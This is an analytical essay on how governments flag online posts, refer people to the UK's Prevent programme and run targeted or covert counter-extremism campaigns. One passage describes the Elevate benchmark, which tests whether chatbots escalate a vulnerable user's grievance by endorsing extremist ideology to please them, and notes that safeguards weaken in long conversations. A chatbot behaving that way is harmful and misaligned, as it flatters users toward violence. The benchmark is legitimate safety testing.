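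Critics say the monitoring extended well beyond falsehoods. Silkie Carlo (2026), director of the privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch, submitted records to the inquiry that people had obtained by requesting their own data. A May 2020 entry listed the Conservative MP David Davis, who had questioned the modelling behind lockdown, among users who were "highly critical of the government". Logically recorded a tweet linking to a petition against vaccine passports on Parliament's website. It also marked a tweet by Carlo comparing vaccine passports with mandatory vaccination as a possible breach of Twitter's terms.

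Recording a post is different from asking a platform to remove it, and Carlo does not know whether officials passed hers to Twitter. Logically, quoted by the Free Speech Union, another campaign group, said it sometimes included accurate posts because others might "weaponise" them. That reason could apply to almost any effective criticism of a policy.

Storey stated that dealing with platforms was outside the remit of the Rapid Response Unit, a separate Cabinet Office media team. But records obtained by Carlo's group show that the unit flagged six posts in April 2020 that then came down. The only correspondence released concerned a post in which a courier described his route delivering Covid tests, which could be a security concern but is not disinformation. An official asked Facebook to remove the post "urgently", arguing that it put test centres at risk. Facebook later replied that the courier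 had disabled his own account.

The safeguards were also not set out in a single written policy during most of the Covid work. Officials began to compile one in autumn 2021 and finalised it in March 2023, although Storey maintains that it codified existing practice. The ban on referring posts by politicians and journalists leaves everyone else without equivalent protection, as Big Brother Watch objected in *Government’s secret counter-disinformation policies revealed*. The group's lawyers saw little or no chance of winning a legal challenge without someone known to have been affected, and the unit did not tell people when it flagged their posts.

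By Carlo's count, MPs asked ministers 19 times how much content the unit had flagged, and ministers refused to say each time. Paul Scully, the minister responsible at the time, told MPs that the unit looked for trends and was "not some big, shady intelligence unit". In its April 2024 report *Trusted voices*, the UK House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee expressed concern about the unit's transparency, accountability and reach, and asked the government to commission an independent review within 12 months.

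NSOIT gave platforms 180 examples of content in 2024, according to a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *National Security Online Information Team* (2025). Big Brother Watch had already reported a 95 per cent fall in flagging since it published its investigation in January 2023. Both figures suggest a small operation, but neither shows which posts officials chose or how many were removed.

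The Covid Inquiry took a more favourable view of the unit. In *Module 4 Report* (2026), its chair, Baroness Hallett, found "in principle, nothing unlawful or inappropriate" about monitoring vaccine-related material online, as quoted in GB News' *Covid Inquiry 'endorsed state-backed surveillance of lockdown critics'*. Big Brother Watch complained in *Covid Inquiry buried evidence of state surveillance* (2026) that the report had left out the group's evidence. The quoted finding is about monitoring in principle and does not settle whether officials chose the right posts to log or flag.

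### The emails of August 2024

The most revealing messages from NSOIT became public because the US House Judiciary Committee, chaired by the Republican Jim Jordan, subpoenaed them from TikTok during an investigation into foreign speech laws. *The Telegraph* reported on them in 2025, and Shannon Cook summarised its account for the radio station LBC in *Secretive Whitehall 'spy' unit used by Government to target social media posts*.

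Officials wrote to TikTok on 3 and 4 August 2024, the worst weekend of the riots, when crowds were attacking asylum hotels. The first email described large volumes of "anti-immigrant content directed at Muslim and Jewish communities". It also mentioned "concerning narratives" about "two-tier" policing, the claim that police treated white protesters more harshly than others. The officials asked what TikTok was seeing and what it had done in response. *Britain's expanding censorship machine* (Attenborough, 2025), written for the Free Speech Union, quotes this email but omits the words about Muslim and Jewish communities. The omission makes the email look more like a complaint about opinions on immigration than it was.

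The next day an official sent TikTok a link to a video of someone scrolling through a rejected freedom of information request about the location of asylum hotels. The official noted that it called asylum seekers "undocumented fighting age males", asked TikTok to assess it and added that there was "a definite sense of urgency". In a separate exchange, officials raised a video on X of men waving Pakistani flags in Manchester, with a caption comparing the city to Islamabad. They believed the account had shared it "to incite fear of the Muslim community".

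None of these examples, as reported, called for violence. The hotel video came closest to posing a physical danger, since helping a crowd find a hotel could have got people killed that weekend. But the authority had rejected the request, so the document probably gave no address, and the remaining objection was to a hostile description of asylum seekers. The Manchester caption was also hostile, and arguably misleading. The two-tier claim was criticism of the police. MPs later found no evidence for it, but people can lawfully be wrong about the police and should be free to criticise them, even during a riot.

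Unlike lawful criticism, posts urging people to attack hotels broke both the criminal law and the platforms' rules. Even Davis, whose views the unit had logged, told *The Telegraph* in August 2024 that the state could legitimately monitor material that might incite violence. Officials may have reported such posts as well. The published emails are a selection that a committee hostile to European speech regulation obtained from one company. They are good evidence that the team contacted a platform about lawful criticism, but not of how often it did so.

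Government sources replied that Jordan's committee had misunderstood the team, whose job was to assess whether companies were acting on harmful content. A spokesperson added that the government has "no role in deciding" what platforms do about legal content for adults. Cook also notes that the emails asked for information, not removal. This fairly describes the first email but is less convincing for the second, because an official who only wanted information would have had little reason to send a link to one video and press for an urgent assessment. Neither Cook nor Attenborough reports what the platforms did with the posts.

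The emails also fit poorly with the team's published procedure. *National Security Online Information Team* (2024), a privacy notice from DSIT, the technology department that now runs the team, allows the team to send platforms links to posts that may break their rules, or summaries of overall trends. The first email could count as such a summary, but the second was about a single post, and the quoted passages do not identify any rule that the post broke.

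In October 2025, an MP asked which statute authorised the team's work. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the team's remit and its accountability to Parliament in his answer, published on Parallel Parliament, but named no statute. A department may not need a specific statute to send an email, but a statute could have required it to keep a public record of its requests.

### India's Sahyog portal

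India uses a formal system on a much larger scale. In October 2024, the Ministry of Home Affairs launched Sahyog, a portal that lets authorised officials and police send removal notices directly to platforms. The notices rely on section 79(3)(b) of the Information Technology Act, under which a company that leaves unlawful material online after a government notice can lose its legal immunity for what its users post.

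The Act already contained a blocking power, section 69A, with more safeguards. A committee drawn from several ministries considers those orders, and platform representatives take part in its meetings, according to the exam-preparation site SuperKalam. X argued in court that officials were using Sahyog to avoid these safeguards. The Karnataka High Court dismissed the challenge in September 2025. It held that X, as a foreign company, could not rely on the constitutional right to free speech, which belongs to citizens, and that social media needed regulation. X said it would appeal, but the portal remained in use in 2026. Indian authors have the free-speech right that X lacked, but they can use it only if they learn that a notice exists.

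The News Minute's *1 takedown order every 68 seconds* attributes 195,000 blocking orders in five months of 2026 to India's national government. Civilsdaily, an exam-preparation site, reports 2,312 orders for the year to October 2025. The increase may be smaller than these numbers suggest, because one order can cover many posts. Civilsdaily also cites a ministry report of more than 111,000 blocked items by March 2025. Business Today's *India seeks takedown of nearly 3 lakh social media posts* (2026) gives a total of 298,000 web addresses between March and July 2026 and attributes over 82 per cent of them to state governments.

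The government said all the flagged material involved cybercrime or other unlawful activity. Removing some of it, such as fraud and deepfakes, is easy to justify. But users also reported losing Instagram posts that supported student protests or criticised the government's policy on ethanol in fuel. The students were protesting about alleged exam leaks and relied on social media to organise, according to Mathrubhumi. They called off the protests in July after the education minister resigned. Police in Delhi have also used the language of public order. Business Standard reported that they had about 300 posts taken down for spreading "rumours" during protests there.

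Short deadlines make these requests harder to resist. In February 2026 India ordered platforms to remove illegal AI-generated content within three hours, according to NDTV's *Government Social Media* page. A company that receives thousands of notices has little time to check whether each post is illegal, and will be tempted to automate removals. India's system is backed by a statute and a court ruling, and NSOIT has neither, yet India's system appears to have restricted far more political speech. A legal basis offers limited protection if officials can issue notices in bulk without prior independent review.

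### An open protocol for crises

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, wants a system agreed in advance to replace improvised contacts between officials and platforms. Its *One year on, has the Government learned the lessons* (2025) proposes that the communications regulator, Ofcom, coordinate platforms, public officials and trusted organisations when false information spreads during an emergency. Clear public policies would govern how the authorities respond. Unlike a private email from a ministry, this system would put a regulator between ministers and platforms and let the public know beforehand who may ask for what.

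Much of what Full Fact wants can be done without removing posts. After a driver hit crowds at Liverpool FC's victory parade in 2025, officials quickly disclosed the suspect's ethnicity, and Full Fact believes this helped prevent further false stories. It also wants platforms to fast-track corrections. Community Notes, which lets X users add context to each other's posts, had little effect during the 2024 riots. The think tank Demos found that only 4.6 per cent of the notes in its dataset ever became publicly visible.

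Ofcom consulted in 2025 on a narrower plan, covering only crises that involve certain kinds of illegal content. Full Fact objects that this would have missed much of the misinformation after Southport. Civil libertarians see the narrowness as an advantage. Big Brother Watch acknowledged in its *Science Innovation and Tech Committee submission on algorithms and misinformation* (2025) that a lot of online content is untrue, but warned that attempts to regulate "misinformation" threaten free speech when the content is legal. The two sides disagree about whether a legal falsehood can be dangerous enough, for a few days, to justify official action against it.

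Official knowledge is also least reliable at the start of a crisis. In March 2020, Facebook banned advertisements for face masks, partly to prevent misleading medical claims. By June, the British government had made masks compulsory on public transport. A protocol that used official guidance to decide which posts to remove could have suppressed early arguments for masks.

Regular meetings with officials can put pressure on platforms. The House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026) describes more than a dozen meetings of a crisis-response group under the EU's disinformation code, at which the European Commission asked platforms about "policy changes". A question is weaker evidence of pressure than a demand, and the report is the work of the committee's Republican majority. But it also quotes Google staff writing that companies did not "really have a choice"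 about joining the supposedly voluntary schemes, which is harder to dismiss. Ofcom can fine platforms under the Online Safety Act, so they might also treat its suggestions as compulsory.

An emergency protocol could also become permanent, as the Counter Disinformation Cell did, although it too was meant to operate only in emergencies. A protocol could set an end date for each activation, limit removal requests to illegal content and require officials to publish every request. Publishing immediately might spread a rumour further or reveal the address of an asylum hotel. Delaying publication by a few weeks and redacting some details would deal with most of that risk, and the people whose posts officials had flagged could then find out and object.

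## Identifying and referring people thought to be radicalising

Besides removing posts, officials can try counter-radicalisation when they think someone may be moving towards violence but has committed no crime. Britain's programme, Prevent, began in 2003 with a focus on Islamist terrorism and expanded in 2011 to cover all forms, including extreme-right terrorism. It also pays for messages to rebut extremist propaganda, but most of the controversy concerns its system for referring individuals to the police. Until recently, referrals depended mostly on someone who knew the person or had noticed something worrying. The Home Office is now testing ways to find such people online, and Canada's government has put pressure on an AI company that did not report a dangerous user.

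### From a teacher's worry to a police file

The Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015 obliges schools, universities, health bodies, councils, prisons and the police to consider in their work how to stop people being drawn into terrorism. A teacher who notices something worrying should check it with the school's safeguarding lead and, if the concern remains, send a referral form to the police. Relatives, neighbours and strangers can make referrals too. The Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026) describes a referral as a safeguarding measure that does not lead to a criminal record.

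Anderson (2025) sets out the later steps in *Lessons for Prevent*, a review he wrote as the programme's interim independent commissioner. A police intelligence unit checks the person against police records. A specialist officer then makes an initial assessment and, with a supervisor's approval, either closes the case or gathers more information. Gathering more information requires a reasonable suspicion that a Prevent issue is present, "however minor". To go further, the officer needs reasonable grounds to believe that the person is vulnerable to being drawn into terrorism.

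Cases that meet this test go to a Channel panel, a monthly meeting chaired by the local council and attended by police, schools, health services and social workers. If the panel adopts the case, it asks the person, or a parent if the person is under 18, to agree to a support plan. The plan may include mentoring, theological guidance, careers advice, or help with housing or mental health. Mentors normally hold at least four to six sessions. The panel reviews the person's progress six and twelve months after the case ends. If someone refuses support but still seems dangerous, the police can manage the case instead, with help from other agencies.

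The Home Office calls Channel voluntary, but the person's consent is needed only for the support, not for the referral, the police records check or the information gathering. According to Rights & Security International, a campaign group, children and their parents usually do not realise that a referral has happened, while police make it available to other officers as intelligence.

Police keep referral data for six years after closing a case, or longer if they have a policing purpose. A 12-year-old whose case is closed within weeks will stay in their files until at least the age of 18. A 2023 review by William Shawcross suggested keeping the data for less time to make people more confident about referring, but officials decided that the risks of doing so outweighed the benefits. Taking part in Channel does not show up in employment background checks, but the police can share information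 with MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, where this is necessary and proportionate.

### The figures for the year to September 2025

The Home Office's latest statistics for England and Wales, published on 6 August 2026, record 10,293 referrals involving 9,957 people, according to SACPA's *Extreme rightwing referrals to Prevent rise 42% amid record anti-terror reporting* (2026). That was 39 per cent more than in the previous year and the highest total since records began in 2015. The percentages below are calculated from figures for the later stages given by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

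| Stage | Cases | Share of referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Referred to Prevent | 10,293 | 100% |
| Discussed by a Channel panel | 2,159 | 21% |
| Adopted by a panel | 1,810 | 18% |
| Consented to support | about 1,010 | 10% |

The police identified no ideology in 56 per cent of referrals. STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high* lists 860 referrals for Islamist extremism, slightly fewer than the year before, and 818 for a fascination with extreme violence or mass-casualty attacks. Another 353 involved several ideologies with none dominant, 95 concerned the "incel" subculture of men who resent women for rejecting them, and 32 concerned left-wing extremism. Referrals for extreme right-wing ideology rose by 42 per cent. Children aged 11 to 15 were the largest age group, at 36 per cent.

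The rise in referrals may not mean that more people are radicalising. Practitioners across the country told Anderson that referrals jumped in early 2025, after publicity about the Southport attacker's history with Prevent. Anderson thought the television drama *Adolescence*, about a boy who kills a classmate, might also have prompted some referrals. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a researcher told MPs that teachers were "hypervigilant" because they feared the consequences of missing a case. MPs also heard that panels adopted 17 per cent of referrals from schools and colleges in 2025, up from 7 to 9 per cent previously, and that the increase partly reflected a change in method. The higher rate is therefore weak evidence that referrals have become more accurate.

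### Nearly 6,000 people diverted

In November 2025 the government told Parliament that Prevent had, since 2015, helped "nearly 6,000 people" turn away from radicalisation (UK Parliament, *Prevent Statistics 2025*, 2025). By August 2026 the Home Office put the figure at "over 6,000".

The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, gave a more precise figure in a June 2026 letter, the Home Office's *Response to Lord Anderson's 'Lessons for Prevent' Report* (2026). She wrote that over 5,700 people consented to interventions between 2015 and 2025, out of more than 66,000 referrals. The "nearly 6,000" appears to be the same count, rounded up. This count shows how many people accepted help, but not how many were heading for terrorism or changed direction because of Prevent.

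Counting the people who agree to support does not separate successes from cases like that of Ali Harbi Ali, who murdered the MP Sir David Amess in 2021. His school had referred him in 2014, and a panel adopted his case. He met a mentor once and hid his real beliefs. The further meetings that police had commissioned never took place.

Anderson reports that the great majority of people who leave Channel are assessed as posing no further radicalisation concern. Some of them may be pretending, as Ali did. And since hardly anyone referred to Prevent would ever have committed an attack, a programme that did nothing would also have an excellent record. To measure Channel's effect, researchers would need to follow its participants and a comparison group of similar people who received no support for many years. Such a study is unlikely because it is hard to justify withholding help from people who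 may be dangerous. But Anderson's team verified four cases in which mentoring seemed decisive, and he considers it beyond dispute that Channel can work for some people.

The National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026) reached a similar view. It found evidence of a positive impact on people who received support, but concluded that it is "inherently difficult to prove" that Prevent reduces terrorism. Prevent Watch (2026), which campaigns against the programme, claimed in the headline of its response that the auditors had found no evidence that Prevent was effective. That is wrong about the people who received support. The group has a stronger case when it cites the auditors' criticism that the Home Office has done little to evaluate Channel.

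### Lawful opinions and a missed killer

Critics complain that people are referred to Prevent for lawful opinions. The duty to be alert does extend beyond violence to non-violent extremism and to "divisive or intolerant narratives" that can reasonably be linked to terrorism. Anderson finds this sensible, but it leaves teachers and nurses to decide which lawful opinions can reasonably be linked to terrorism.

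Holly Passmore, an influencer from County Durham who campaigns against antisemitism, told *The Telegraph* that two police officers came to her door three weeks after she returned from a press trip to Israel. Someone had referred her anonymously, and the officers asked about her links to Israel and whether she planned to go back. In 2024 the mother of a Jewish boy described an "interrogation" after he was referred for saying that there are only two genders. Prevent Watch publicises both cases. Both accounts come from the people affected, and the referrals may have contained more. But Passmore's case shows that a stranger who dislikes someone's politics may be able to send the police to their house anonymously.

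Other critics focus on how Prevent treats Muslims. Amnesty International UK calls the programme discriminatory, and several United Nations bodies have made similar criticisms. Anderson replies that the statistics do not support this criticism, and the latest ones partly support him, since only 8 per cent of referrals concerned Islamist extremism. LBC reports that 68 per cent of people whose ethnicity was recorded were white and 18 per cent were Asian. However, almost half the referrals recorded no ethnicity, and a breakdown by ethnicity cannot show how often Muslims were referred for behaviour that teachers would have ignored in others.

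The opposite complaint is that Prevent misses dangerous people. Axel Rudakubana's school referred him three times between 2019 and 2021, and each time the police closed the case without sending it to a Channel panel. An assessor had recommended gathering more information, which Anderson believes the police should have done. Rudakubana had no clear ideology, but in June 2019 the programme's leaders had written to ask panels to treat an obsessive interest in massacres as a possible sign of vulnerability. Nobody can know whether a Channel mentor would have changed anything.

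The Home Office has since lowered the risk of repeating that mistake. Under guidance published in February 2026, people can be referred without having a clear ideology, and a senior police officer must now approve the closure of any repeat case. By contrast, Shawcross had argued in 2023 that people with mixed or unclear ideologies were filling the system, although he knew of no terrorist attack in Britain by such a person. The auditors found that panels now discuss more borderline cases, which increases the risk that different areas will treat similar people differently.

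In the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Sara Khan, a former government adviser on extremism, blamed part of the problem on confusing extremism with terrorism and proposed a separate directorate for extremism and social cohesion. This could stop Prevent from treating offensive opinions as a terrorism risk. But Khan also wants new powers against extremist groups that stay below the terrorism threshold, so her plan might still interfere with lawful opinion.

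The Children's Commissioner found that 79 per cent of the 4,715 referrals of children in the year to March 2025 closed without progressing through the programme. A warning system that asks teachers to speak up when they are unsure should produce many false alarms, so the share of cases that never receive support is weaker evidence of failure than Amnesty takes it to be. The harm false alarms do depends on what happens to the people referred, including how long the police keep their details. Lowering the threshold would catch more people like Rudakubana, but also more people like Passmore. Only better information about each person can reduce both missed threats and false alarms, which is why officials find AI attractive.

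### The arithmetic of screening everyone

Suppose that 500 people in a population of 50 million are planning serious violence. An AI system reads everyone's posts and flags 90 per cent of these people, but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It therefore flags 450 people who are planning violence and nearly 500,000 who are not, so about 1 in 1,100 of the people flagged is planning violence.

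The general formula, a form of Bayes' theorem, is:

**Chance that a flagged person is dangerous = (s × p) ÷ (s × p + f × (1 − p))**

Here *p* is the share of the population that is dangerous (the base rate), *s* is the share of dangerous people the test flags, and *f* is the share of harmless people it flags. In the example, *p* is 1 in 100,000, *s* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.01. A flag raises the probability that someone is dangerous about 90-fold, but only to about 1 in 1,100.

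Even if the system were improved to wrongly flag only 1 harmless person in 1,000, only about 1 flag in 112 would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only 1 harmless person in 111,000. Catching all 500 dangerous people instead of 450 would barely raise the share of correct flags, because harmless people vastly outnumber dangerous ones.

Police could not investigate half a million people, which is nearly 50 times the number of referrals Prevent received in its busiest year. They would have to either ignore most of the flags, and might then miss the real attackers, or act on them with little checking.

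The example also assumes that the software can identify future terrorists with 90 per cent success, and nobody has shown that any test comes close to that. An independent commission on counter-terrorism concluded in 2025 that there was "no evidence that radicalisation is a predictor" of who will become a terrorist, according to GB News' *Prevent counter-terrorism programme 'failing to keep Britain safe', damning reports says*. If the commission is right, a system that detects signs of radicalisation would flag dangerous and harmless people at similar rates, so its flags would give almost no information about who is dangerous.

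A flag is more likely to be correct if the tool only ranks people already referred. Suppose 50 of 10,000 referred people are dangerous. The same test would flag 45 of them and about 100 others, so nearly 1 flag in 3 would be correct. The test would probably do worse in practice, because many of the harmless people would have been referred for saying the same sorts of things as the dangerous ones. If it wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the harmless people, about 1 flag in 23 would be correct. That may still be useful for deciding which files an experienced officer should read first.

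A ranking tool also brings nobody new to the attention of the police. Its main danger is that it may rank a dangerous person near the bottom. Software trained on past cases with a clear ideology might have given Rudakubana a low score, and a busy officer might then have closed his file even faster. A low score delays a case if officers still read every file and use the ranking to set the order of work, but people could die if officers use it to close cases.

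The Home Office's online pilots fall between these two uses. Mahmood wrote that they combine data and analytics to identify risk signals on social media and other platforms. The department is also working with technology companies to find people at risk of engaging with illegal terrorist content and refer them to Prevent before they commit an offence. People who repeatedly look for such material are a much smaller group than everyone who is angry online, and probably a more dangerous one, so flagging them should produce fewer false alarms for each real threat. That ratio would worsen if the pilots expanded to include hostile opinions. The department also wants schools to act more consistently on alerts from software that monitors pupils' internet use. This could generate many referrals from a population containing very few future attackers.

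### Tumbler Ridge and the pressure on OpenAI

AI companies can see things that teachers and platforms cannot, because people tell chatbots about thoughts they would not post publicly. In February 2026, a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, raised the question of what a company should do with such knowledge. Windeler and Rice write in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* that the shooter allegedly used ChatGPT to plan the attack. OpenAI did not contact local police, despite recommendations from its own safety team. When the company revealed that it had banned the shooter's account, the Canadian government threatened to intervene, according to Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism*.

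OpenAI had already singled out the account, so this was not a failure of mass screening. People who had reviewed the case thought the police should know. A ban protected the company's product but not the people the user might attack. If the conversations described a real plan, reporting them would have been justified.

Still, a rule has to cover every account that looks similar, including those of novelists, frightened relatives and teenagers trying to be shocking. To judge where the threshold should be, outsiders would need to know how many other users the company bans for violent content and how many of them go on to harm anyone. A government that threatens a company after a massacre also gives it a reason to report too much, because the company will face public anger for failing to report one attacker but probably not for reporting a thousand harmless users. The same pressure makes teachers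 hypervigilant, and the company has far more people to watch than they do.

### A deradicalisation chatbot and a test for chatbots

ThroughLine, a New Zealand startup, is developing an alternative. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired it to connect users at risk of self-harm, domestic violence or eating disorders with a network of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries. Its founder, Elliot Taylor, told Reuters in April 2026 that he wanted to extend the service to violent extremism. The new service would probably combine a chatbot trained with expert help and referrals to mental health services run by people. ThroughLine was discussing guidance with the Christchurch Call, an initiative that governments and technology companies set up after a terrorist murdered 51 people at two New Zealand mosques in 2019. The technology was then in testing, with no release date.

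Taylor argues that if a chatbot shuts down when someone discloses a crisis, nobody else learns about it and the person may get no support. A referral would at least offer them somewhere to go. Henry Fraser, an AI researcher at Queensland University of Technology, supports the idea but thinks its success may depend on the quality of the services and follow-up behind it. Even a well-designed chatbot would achieve little if it sent people to a helpline whose staff had never dealt with extremism. Experiments on belief change provide only indirect evidence about whether the chatbot itself could change an extremist's mind.

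Ordinary chatbots also need to avoid radicalising vulnerable users further. The Christchurch Call Foundation and Digital Public Square, a Canadian non-profit, built the Elevate benchmark to test this. Its designers use research on real extremist material to write opening messages that a vulnerable person might send, and ask experts to check that they are realistic. A simulated user then holds a long conversation with the chatbot, since safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on. Judges score the chatbot's replies against agreed criteria.

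In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, Mackenzie Rice, who works on the project, explained its design to Jankowicz (2026). The team tested 11 chatbots in two kinds of conversation. In one, the simulated user seeks information, and the chatbot has to recognise when to refuse or give only a partial answer. In the other, the user expresses a grievance, and the chatbot has to avoid escalating it, which it could do by endorsing an extremist ideology to please the user. A chatbot fails a conversation when most judges fail it.

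Rice said the team did not require unanimity because people disagree about what counts as harmful at this early stage. That is reasonable for a benchmark, where a disputed result lowers a company's score, but it would be a poor basis for reporting users to the police. If experts with a full transcript and written criteria cannot agree whether a conversation is dangerous, an automated filter working at speed will not resolve the disagreement. Elevate uses simulated people, so it can show how a chatbot responds to a grievance, but not whether the response makes a real person more or less violent.

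### Offering help and reporting to the police

In the screening example, about 1,100 harmless people are flagged for each dangerous one. If a company responds by offering a helpline number, the harmless users lose a few seconds and may feel insulted. If it reports everyone flagged, those 1,100 people may face police checks, home visits or a file that lasts for years. Offering help is therefore acceptable on much weaker evidence than reporting someone.

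Users can ignore offers of help, and a link to a counsellor is unlikely to stop someone who has chosen a target and bought a weapon. A company that learns of a specific, credible and imminent plan should tell the police, and a trained person should read the conversation before making that decision. Vague anger, an extreme opinion or an interest in past attacks should not by itself be enough to justify a report.

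Reporting can also drive away the people a company most needs to reach. Taylor observes that people in distress tell chatbots things they are too embarrassed to tell a person. They may stop if they expect the police to read what they write. A 2025 study by New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights found that heavier moderation under pressure from law enforcement had pushed sympathisers of militant groups towards less regulated services such as Telegram. AI users could similarly switch to models running on their own computers, which no company monitors.

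If a company referred a user to Prevent, the support would be voluntary, as Mahmood emphasised, but the referral would go to the police first. A user who thought they were only being offered counselling could end up with a police file even if they declined it. ThroughLine has not decided whether its service will alert the authorities about dangerous users. If it will, it should tell users so before they start talking. Otherwise, a chatbot presented as a confidential source of help would be encouraging people to incriminate themselves, much like the undercover personas sold to American police.

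## Targeted adverts and counter-extremism campaigns

Officials never learn the names of most people they hope to influence, so they cannot refer them to Prevent, but they can reach them through advertising. Facebook, Instagram and Google sort their users by age, location, language and interests so that companies can target adverts at them, and a police force or ministry can buy the same service.

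### How a campaign is built

*Influence Policing* (Horgan, Collier and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with Police Scotland's communications team to describe the force's "That Guy" campaign against sexual violence, which followed the usual steps. The team first chose its audience. Police campaigns had often told women how to protect themselves, but this one asked young men to challenge their friends' behaviour.

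The team then built a profile of that audience from academic research, police data and advice from charities. The profile suggested that male sexual entitlement was a key cause of the violence and that groups of friends reinforced it. This led to the message "Don't be that guy".

The force bought adverts to deliver the message and targeted young men in Scotland by location, age, relationship status, interest in dating and pornography, and the words they used on Twitter. It also paid influencers the audience already followed.

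These campaigns are weakest at the last step, measuring the response. *Influence Policing* (Collier, Stewart and colleagues, 2023), an earlier and longer report on the same research, found that evaluations relied heavily on "vanity" metrics, such as the views and clicks that platforms report. A click on an advert doesn't show whether the viewer later spoke up when a friend harassed a woman. One Police Scotland officer said that a campaign on domestic abuse or sexual crime might take decades to show results.

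Generative AI has changed the writing step most. A large language model can turn one message into hundreds of versions for different ages, places and languages, and image generators can illustrate each one. Britain's Government Communication Service, the professional body for civil servants who work in communications, has its own AI drafting tool, GCS Assist. Platforms have also automated much of the advert buying, though officials still choose the audience and the aim. The platforms' software tries several versions of an advert and shows the one that gets the best response to more people, and Meta's can also generate the versions.

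Producing more versions of an advert does not necessarily make a campaign more persuasive. In a 2024 experiment by Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts with more than 8,000 participants, GPT-4 wrote political messages tailored to each person's characteristics. The messages changed minds, but on the whole the tailored ones did no better than generic ones. The more certain benefit for a government is that cheap variants let it address small groups that were previously not worth the cost of a separate advert.

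### Influence policing

Horgan and colleagues coined the term "influence policing" for the use of targeted adverts and behavioural psychology to prevent crime directly, rather than inform the public about it. They collected more than 12,000 adverts from Meta's Ad Library, a public archive of adverts on Facebook and Instagram, and studied 21 internal documents from Police Scotland. Five English police forces and the national forces of Scotland and Northern Ireland had invested significantly in such campaigns since 2021. The Home Office, the National Crime Agency and counter-terrorism police also ran them. The archive excludes adverts on other companies' platforms, such as Google and TikTok, so the total number of adverts must be higher.

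Many of the campaigns are easy to defend. When someone searches for an illegal online service, the National Crime Agency can show an advert warning that using it is a crime. In its Cyber Choices campaign, the agency used search histories to reach teenagers who might start hacking, and told them that the same skills could get them a good job. This is persuasion in the narrow sense, because it gives teenagers a reason they can check.

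Exit Hate, a charity that helps people leave the far right, ran a more intrusive campaign, with separate adverts for young people on the far right, parents and local social workers. The campaign found the young people by selecting users who liked personalities and sports that its designers associated with the far right, and excluding those who had shown an interest in left-wing or progressive ideas. Another version targeted socially conservative fathers in several dozen very small villages, many of them around Knowsley, near Liverpool, where far-right disorder broke out six months later. Horgan and colleagues suspect that intelligence about far-right recruitment guided the choice of places, though they call this speculation.

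If they are right, the campaign chose its places well. It had much less evidence for choosing individuals, although anyone it chose by mistake only saw an advert they didn't need. But the method also treats progressive opinions as a sign that someone isn't dangerous. That may be a fair guess when the far right is the only danger being considered, but using the same profile to decide whom to investigate would be indefensible.

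The Home Office went furthest, in a campaign aimed at people in northern France and Belgium who might cross the Channel in small boats to seek asylum. It divided them into more than 650 segments, some with fewer than a thousand people. One segment was Vietnamese people in Brussels or Calais who were travelling away from their families. The adverts, in Arabic, Pashto and Vietnamese, showed sinking boats, dogs searching lorries and military-style drones.

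Collier and colleagues judged this unethical because it invasively targeted extremely vulnerable people. The frightening picture of a sinking boat can be defended as an accurate warning, since the crossing does kill people. On Noggle's account of manipulation, fear that fits the danger involves no mistake. The targeting is harder to defend this way, because someone who is alone in a foreign city may be easier to frighten, and the Home Office was using an advertising system that could single out people in that position.

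Platforms have restricted or removed the options that let advertisers select people by ethnicity or religion. Many law enforcement bodies have responded by using substitutes such as postcodes, languages and detailed interests, so rules meant to protect minorities have led to more intimate profiling of them. Collier and colleagues found some of the resulting targeting of Muslim and Black communities "particularly troubling".

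Outsiders can often see these adverts but not who they were aimed at. Collier and colleagues found little central oversight and an unclear legal position, although the National Crime Agency had much more developed checks than most. Scotland benefited from a single national team with authority to refuse unsuitable campaigns, but its good practice depended on the judgement of a few experienced people. The researchers recommended a public register of campaigns and the targeting behind them. Meta's archive already provides some of this information, and it may have exposed details that agencies meant to keep secret. A register would be more dependable because it would not rely on an American company's decision to keep publishing.

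### The Home Office's hidden campaigns

Some of the campaigns that Horgan and colleagues studied played down police branding and used paid influencers or partner organisations to carry the message, because the intended audience disliked the police. The Home Office had used a more secretive version of this approach for years. It set up the Research, Information and Communications Unit (RICU) in 2007 to counter the appeal of terrorism. Middle East Eye's *UK government 'running covert counter-extremism propaganda campaign'* and an investigation by *The Guardian* both described the unit's work in May 2016.

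Officials told Middle East Eye that RICU was modelled on the Information Research Department, a secretive body Britain created in 1948 to fight communism. RICU delivered leaflets to homes, spread messages on social media and fed stories to newspapers. It contracted out much of the work to Breakthrough Media, a London communications company. The extremist threat was real. In its report on the disclosures, IBTimes UK noted that some 800 extremists had travelled from Britain to fight for Islamic State in Syria.

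Several campaigns appeared to come from independent groups. The press widely described Fightback Starts Here, launched in July 2015, as "Muslim-led", but Breakthrough had orchestrated it. Help for Syria offered advice on raising money for refugees. *The Guardian* reported that the campaign had sent leaflets to 760,000 homes and talked to thousands of students at university freshers' fairs, without telling any of them that the government was behind it. According to an extract from the Middle East Eye article on the website of Statewatch, a civil liberties group, some of the organisations fronting campaigns did not know of Breakthrough's government links.

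Breakthrough tried to stay hidden. It asked recruits to sign non-disclosure agreements and offered to wipe hard drives once it had delivered work to the Home Office, according to the *Guardian* article as reposted in Middle East Forum's *Revealed*. The company also said privately that one objective was to promote "a reconciled British Muslim identity". This goes beyond counter-terrorism, such as dissuading a young man from joining Islamic State, because reshaping how millions of Muslims understand themselves is population management, even if the result would be pleasant.

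Officials called the work strategic communications, not propaganda. The Home Office told *The Guardian* that it was proud of helping organisations to challenge Islamic State's ideology, and that sensitive work with vulnerable communities had to take place away from media attention. It said that people who spoke out against extremism were brave and deserved protection, and that it let the organisations decide whether to discuss their work publicly.

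A Muslim campaigner who has received threats has a good reason to keep quiet about government help. But the leaflets could have carried the words "funded by the Home Office" without identifying anyone. An organisation that doesn't know about a relationship also can't decide whether to disclose it.

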